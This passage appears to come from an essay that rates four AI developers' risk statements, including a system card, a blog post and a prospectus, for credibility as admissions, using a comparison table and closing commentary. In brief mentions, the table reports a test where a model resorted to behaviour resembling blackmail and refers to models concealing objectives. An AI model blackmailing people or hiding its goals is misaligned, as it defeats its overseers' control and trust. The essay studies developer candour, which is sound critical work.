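| Specific? | Yes, in context: Anthropic can't say exactly why a model chose a word | No: "consequences" could mean anything | Yes: a described test with a measured rate | Mixed: precise about models concealing objectives, vague about extinction |
| Ignorance or secrecy? | Ignorance, which outside researchers share | Ignorance, though OpenAI was keeping Astra's design secret | Disclosure of a result that Anthropic could have kept quiet | Mostly ignorance about future models |
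| Paired with a boast? | Partly: the essay also predicts a "country of geniuses" | Yes, in the same sentence | Partly: Anthropic published it to launch a new model | Yes: the benefits come first |
| Same story to all? | Mostly, but softer in the prospectus | Partly: more optimistic with would-be founders | Yes: the prospectus also mentions behaviour resembling blackmail | Softer than Amodei's own warnings |
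| Costly? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes: alarming headlines about a product on sale | Leaving the warnings out could have cost more |
| Followed by action? | Yes, research, but no promise to hold models back | Some: new safeguards and a phased release | Yes: later training greatly reduced the blackmail, but Anthropic released Opus 4 anyway | The risk factors promise none |

Adding up the good results in each column would repeat the mistake of multiplying ratios that are not independent. Specific admissions tend to do more damage to the developer because they are specific, so the total would count much the same quality twice in the system card's favour.

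The system card is still the best evidence of candour among the four, because Anthropic could have left the result out and few outsiders would have known. But the document was not neutral, since Anthropic designed the exercise with policymakers in mind. An observer can accept the result as honest and still ask how many less striking tests Anthropic ran.

Altman's post is almost certainly true, but it does worst because it gives the public very little to act on and would have suited OpenAI whether or not he was worried. Amodei's sentence is more informative, and independent researchers agree with it.

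The prospectus is too mixed to judge as a whole. Its warning about extinction is vague, but its admission that Anthropic may become less able to measure its models' alignment is specific and unwelcome to customers. An investor has more reason to trust that admission than the rest of the document. Similarly, the Supreme Court would have trusted what Harris said about his own part in moving the cocaine, but not what he said about who owned it.
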